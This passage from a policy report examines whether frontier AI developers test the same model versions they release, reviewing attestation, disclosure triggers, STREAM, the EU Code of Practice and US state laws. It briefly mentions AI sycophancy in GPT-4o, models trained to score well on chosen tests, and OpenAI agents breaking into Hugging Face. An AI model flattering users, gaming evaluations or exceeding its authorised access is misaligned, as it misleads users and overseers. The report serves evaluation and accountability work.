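Routine updates would create another difficulty. If each code Ristea and Mavroudis collected stood for a different configuration, one dated model name would need dozens of approved measurements. Measuring the weights, system prompt and serving software separately would be more practical. Users could then see that a provider had updated its software but kept the tested weights.

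A provider could instead use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that it ran a particular model but doesn't reveal the weights. Such proofs don't depend on trusted hardware, but Cai and colleagues note that they still take a great deal of computation for large models. Cryptographic guarantees also hold only under certain assumptions, and *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) points to gaps between those assumptions and real audits. Even perfect attestation would show only that the served model is the tested one, and the test could still have been poor.

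### Three triggers for disclosure or new tests

Knowing that a system has changed doesn't settle whether the developer should test it again. Existing rules often refer to "material" or "substantial" changes without defining them clearly. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers instead:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift in benchmark scores or refusals, or a new dangerous ability | Repeat the full evaluation |
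| Drift | A measurable shift in the answers to a large set of prompts | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, filters, routing, tools, computing budget or similar parts | Disclose the change within a fixed period |

The component trigger is the easiest to apply, because a provider knows when it has changed a filter. Outsiders would also learn about changes they can rarely identify on their own. But for a router that learns continuously, like GPT-5's, the rule would have to specify how often the provider must report.

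The capability trigger is partly circular, since a provider has to test the changed model to find out whether it must test it. Running a short set of automated tests after every update would help, and the provider would run the full evaluation only if those tests showed a large change. Abraham and Bucknall offer their thresholds only as illustrations, so someone would still have to decide how large a change matters. Providers might also train their models to do well on the chosen tests. Keeping the questions secret or changing them regularly would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

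The GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows another weakness. The capability trigger probably wouldn't have caught it, because OpenAI's standard tests missed the sycophancy. The drift trigger might have, but it would have required only new documentation. The component trigger covers parts such as prompts and filters but not the weights, so it would have applied to the emergency change to the system prompt but not to the update that made it necessary. I would also require providers to disclose every change to the weights, including updates like the improved o1 of December 2024.

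Overall scores can also hide old failures that an update brings back. In *SURE*, Han, Jung and Lee therefore compare the old and new versions on the same fixed set of requests to determine whether to release the update, block it or escalate the decision. This comparison is a better basis for a trigger than a change in the average score, but it can't guarantee safety after the next update. *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, another 2026 paper, proves that tests of a model's visible answers can't reliably show whether it will stay aligned once its developer changes it. Providers therefore shouldn't exempt an update from testing just because the previous version passed.

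Outsiders would also need permission to check whether providers follow the rules. Six of the nine developers in the audit restrict benchmarking, either directly or through broad clauses about competing products. Anthropic used such a clause to withdraw OpenAI's access to Claude in July 2025, and benchmarking was among Anthropic's concerns, according to press reports. Abraham and Bucknall therefore propose legal protection for people who test models in good faith for research or auditing. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider.

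Researchers can make their results easier to check without waiting for new rules. *ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies* proposes that papers relying on a hosted model include a small set of repeatable checks, such as whether the model still refuses certain requests. If a later team gets a different result, it can run these checks first to see whether the model has changed.

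## What do company policies, reporting standards and laws require?

Most existing rules leave developers a lot of freedom over which version they test. STREAM, a reporting standard proposed by McCaslin and colleagues, is the clearest about naming the tested version, but it accepts tests on a version earlier than the released one. The EU's Code of Practice is stricter about updates and requires developers to assess some of them before release. California, New York and Illinois require new disclosures when a developer "substantially" modifies a model, but developers largely decide for themselves what counts as substantial.

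### Company policies

McCaslin and colleagues quote OpenAI's promise to publish "the scope of testing performed", its capability results and its reasons for releasing a model. Anthropic has promised to release "key information" about evaluation and deployment, except for sensitive details. Either promise could cover naming the tested checkpoint, but a company could also describe its tests at length without naming it.

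Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers every frontier model the company plans to release. It also covers significant changes in how a model already in use is deployed, such as letting customers fine-tune it, if the earlier safety reports no longer reasonably apply. Small updates are covered if they turn out to be unexpectedly capable. OpenAI therefore has to run some tests on a small update before it knows whether the framework applies.

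Anthropic's May 2025 policy required the company to assess a model fully if automated tests suggested a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better training methods), or once six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Numerical triggers like these are easier to check than verbal ones, but they suit large changes. The training between a near-final checkpoint and a release may take only weeks, so it could stay below both triggers and still matter, as it did for o1-preview's performance on software repairs.

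Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies, credits the policy with outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. A reviewer with access to internal records could check whether the tested and released snapshots match, if the review's scope includes that check.

Five of the nine companies have published a safety framework, and these frameworks rarely contain numerical thresholds. A developer needs a value for *T* in the rule-out formula to show how much a model can still improve before its rating must change. Without one, the developer can more easily decide afterwards that an improvement didn't matter. The institute's reviewers also criticized OpenAI for letting its leadership override its Safety Advisory Group, and Google DeepMind for having no internal or external audit mechanism for its framework.

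In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit Californian and EU requirements, with the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. In August, it announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI had concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

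These events support METR's point that a model can be dangerous before release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes work on stronger safeguards at every stage of training. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI is the only company that discloses how its outside tests relate to internal use, and those tests finished only after a period of broad internal use. Testing the exact version that was later released wouldn't have helped during that period.

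Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused "deployment-focused" reinforcement learning for two weeks. Judging by its name, this is probably the kind of late training that can make a released model differ from the tested checkpoint. Such a pause would be a convenient time to run slow tests, because the weights don't change during it.

### STREAM's criteria for versions and safeguards

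STREAM has two criteria that deal directly with mismatches. McCaslin and colleagues set a minimum for each and a higher standard for full credit:

| Criterion | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| 3(i), version tested | Identify the versions used in each evaluation. State whether any was identical to the deployed one, and whether it had the full set of safeguards or a reduced set. | If the evaluation used only earlier or alternative versions, "provide some estimate of its capability difference to the deployed model". |
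| 3(ii), safeguards active | State which safeguards were active in each evaluation and whether testers tried to get around them. Disclose if the only adversarial tests used a model with reduced safeguards. | Describe how rigorous those attempts were, or explain why there were none. Where relevant, report how far refusals affected the results. |

STREAM doesn't require developers to test the released model, but a developer that relies on an earlier version has to estimate *d*, the gain from later training. A developer that tests the deployed version gets full credit on 3(i) by meeting only the minimum requirement.

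McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that there is no established method for comparing the tested and released versions of a model, so they accept whichever method seems most reasonable to the evaluator. A developer could run both versions on the same benchmark, or describe the differences in training and their likely effects. A brief qualitative description is enough.

OpenAI's later explanation for o1 would probably have earned full credit under STREAM's criterion for model version, even though it didn't measure how much o1's dangerous capabilities had changed. STREAM assesses how clearly a developer reports its evaluations, so a weak argument can score well if it is reported clearly. A stricter criterion would require at least one result from the same test on both the tested and released versions.

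That test would also have to be hard enough. McCaslin and colleagues suggest a benchmark that isn't saturated, meaning that models haven't yet reached the highest score it can usefully measure. In OpenAI's results on a virology test with one correct answer per question, for example, o1 and o3 both scored 59%. When SecureBio later used the harder format it recommends, in which a model must find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A developer that compared two checkpoints in the easier format could miss a real improvement.

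STREAM's model answer for 3(i) describes a near-final version of the invented Apex 2.7 without safeguards and a final version with them. If their scores differed, readers couldn't tell whether the later training or the safeguards caused the difference. A third version, either near-final with safeguards or final without them, would help separate the two. The time stamps also mix date formats. "15/12/2024" puts the day first and "1/20/2025" puts the month first, so the near-final version's "1/11/2024" could mean 1 November or 11 January, making the gap between the versions either six weeks or eleven months.

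The example for 3(ii) is more useful because it lets readers judge whether a low score reflects the model's ability or its safeguards. The invented developer lists three safeguards: refusal training, a keyword filter, and unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from the model. It reports that a team spent 240 hours over six weeks on methods for getting around them, and another 12 hours on a test with many refusals. Unlearning needs particular care because a determined attacker may be able to recover knowledge that an ordinary test doesn't find.

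For Astra, OpenAI's two ways of scoring refusals partly meet 3(ii), though a plain count of the refused questions would be easier to use.

The first version of STREAM covers only benchmarks for chemical and biological risks. It doesn't apply to o1's hacking and autonomy tests, whose results were the most likely to change with late training. It also doesn't cover studies of how much a model helps people, or red teaming, which developers often run on earlier checkpoints. The standard therefore leaves out the tests that most need version labels. McCaslin and colleagues say STREAM would be fairly easy to extend to other risks.

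### The reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025. They counted how many of the applicable criteria each evaluation met at least partially:

| Report | Evaluation | Criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form questions about biological threats | 8 of 22 |
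| Claude Opus 4 | Highest count for any evaluation | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Highest count for any evaluation | 5 of 19 |

These totals cover items from human comparison scores to grading methods, so a report could score well overall without clearly identifying the tested version. The level of detail can also vary within one card, as the two o3 results show. This is why STREAM requires a version label for each evaluation rather than only a general statement near the front.

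For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one of the three reports met the standard partially or fully. Reed and colleagues conclude that developers could improve quickly by copying one another's best practices. No report met the other seven criteria. None fully described its elicitation, which makes *e*, the ability the testers failed to elicit, hard to estimate. None specified what evidence would have changed its conclusions about the model's capabilities.

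Such a statement would be very useful for a carry-over claim. For example, before the last round of training, a developer could write that it will reopen a Low rating if the model's score on a short hacking test rises by more than 5 points. A gain of 8 points would then be harder to dismiss as incremental.

For most evaluations, two of the researchers scored the report separately and then settled disagreements with the third's help. They also invited the companies to object. Still, the scores involve judgement, and the companies wrote these reports before STREAM existed. The three companies were already among the most open about such tests, so typical reports at the time were probably less detailed.

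The UK institute, AISI, published a protocol for elicitation experiments in July 2025. Reed and colleagues cite it when they explain how strongly prompts, software and computing budgets can affect a score. Such guidance helps testers reduce *e* but not *d*.

### The Future of Life Institute's index

The institute's index includes a direct statement about versions for some companies. Its biosecurity entries from two editions can be compared, beginning with Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025):

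| Edition | Same version in the final safety tests and the release | Changed after the final tests |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4, GLM-4.6 | No model listed |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with all changes described |

OpenAI's public card doesn't name the snapshot OpenAI tested, so readers can't confirm the statement that the GPT-5 versions match from the card alone. The institute also surveys companies and may have relied on OpenAI's answers. A match is of little value if the developer didn't run the relevant tests, and the institute lists no biological or chemical tests for GLM-4.6, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

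"Final" tests also provide only part of the evidence. The institute notes that OpenAI used several pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 and Anthropic used several snapshots of Opus 4.7, including helpful-only ones. Both companies could have run their final tests on the release version and still published important results from earlier ones.

Whether the tested model matches the released one has little visible effect on the grades. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 grades, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all received a C+ for risk assessment, although Google DeepMind had changed its model after the final tests. The grade combines six indicators, and matching versions is only one detail within one of them. Google DeepMind's disclosure may also deserve some credit, because a full description of the changes is more informative than an unsupported claim that two versions are the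 same.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. Developers can sign the Code of Practice to help show that they comply. Its Safety and Security chapter covers the most capable models, which could pose large-scale risks.

Measure 3.2 and an appendix require signatories to evaluate a model with methods that are at least state of the art. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, evaluations must have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the test measures what the tester thinks it measures. External validity means that the result also holds outside the test, which should include the model that people use. Properly reproducing a result requires knowing which version of the model produced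 it. These requirements support naming the tested version and justifying any claim that its results apply to the released model, but they don't plainly require the tested and released weights to be identical.

The Code is more specific about changes. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a Model Report in which they explain why they consider a model's risks acceptable. They must update the report when they have reason to believe this justification no longer holds, for instance because further post-training, new tools or a larger computing budget has materially changed the model. If a signatory makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model.

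This rule covers changes to both the weights and the system around them. It could have applied to the improved o1 of 17 December 2024 if the Code had existed then and the improvement had been material. But the developer is the first to judge whether a change is material, and a developer in OpenAI's position before the sycophantic GPT-4o update might conclude in good faith that it didn't need to update its report.

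Signatories of the Code can also do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. For example, they may not have to appoint independent evaluators. To qualify, the newer model must, among other conditions, not score meaningfully higher than the older one on suitable lightweight benchmarks. This avoids repeating expensive work, provided the benchmarks can detect the relevant change.

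### State laws in the US

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027, as the title of Mondaq's April 2026 article on the law confirms, so it isn't yet in force in December 2026. The Future of Life Institute gives one summary of the disclosure duty for these two laws and Illinois's SB 315. Before or at the same time as deploying a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an existing one, a large developer must publish summaries of:

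- its assessments of catastrophic risk under its own safety framework
- the results
- the involvement of outside evaluators
- other steps it took to follow the framework.

These items do not include the name of the tested version, so a developer could summarize tests on a near-final checkpoint under the released model's name, much as OpenAI did in the original o1 card. Whether the summary is adequate depends partly on the developer's own framework. If the developer clearly promised there to test the release version, its summary of these steps should show whether it did so.

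The trigger also doesn't cover the most common mismatch, in which a developer tests a near-final checkpoint and then trains it further before release. The checkpoint usually hasn't been deployed, so the extra training doesn't count as modifying an existing model. The developer has one new model to report on, however much it trained that model after the tests. The word "substantially" matters only for updates made after release.

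Illinois also requires independent audits. An auditor could compare the internal records of the tested weights with those of the served weights, which outsiders can't do. The benefit depends on whether auditors have to make this comparison and can see the records. The institute's reviewers warn that such requirements will help only if authorities enforce them rigorously rather than treating them as a formality.

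### Where developers decide what counts as a change

The rules with the most specific wording compare as follows:

| Instrument | Must the developer name the tested version? | Must it test the released version? | Which later changes matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 | It promises the "scope of testing" | It must assess each planned frontier release | "Significant" deployment changes and unexpectedly capable updates |
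| STREAM | Yes, for each evaluation | No, but full credit then requires an estimate of the difference | No trigger for new tests |
| EU Code of Practice | Reproducibility implies it | Results must be valid outside the test | "Material" changes, including further post-training |
| California's SB 53 | Not among the required summaries | Depends on the developer's framework | A "substantially modified" version |
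| New York's RAISE Act | Not among the required summaries | Depends on the developer's framework | A "substantially modified" version |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Not among the required summaries | Depends on the developer's framework | A "substantially modified" version |

"Significant", "material" and "substantial" could each refer to the amount of training, the size of the change in test scores or the effect on users. An update can be large by one of these measures but not by another. The GPT-4o update, for example, seemed small to OpenAI but had a large effect on users.

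California partly addresses this by requiring large developers to explain in their published frameworks how they decide that a modification is substantial enough to require new disclosures. Readers can at least compare these definitions and check whether each developer follows its own. But a developer can still define "substantial" narrowly. A definition based only on benchmark scores would have missed that update. Counting every change to the weights would avoid this, but would require a new report even for trivial repairs. Abraham and Bucknall avoid some of this difficulty by using separate triggers for disclosure and for new tests.
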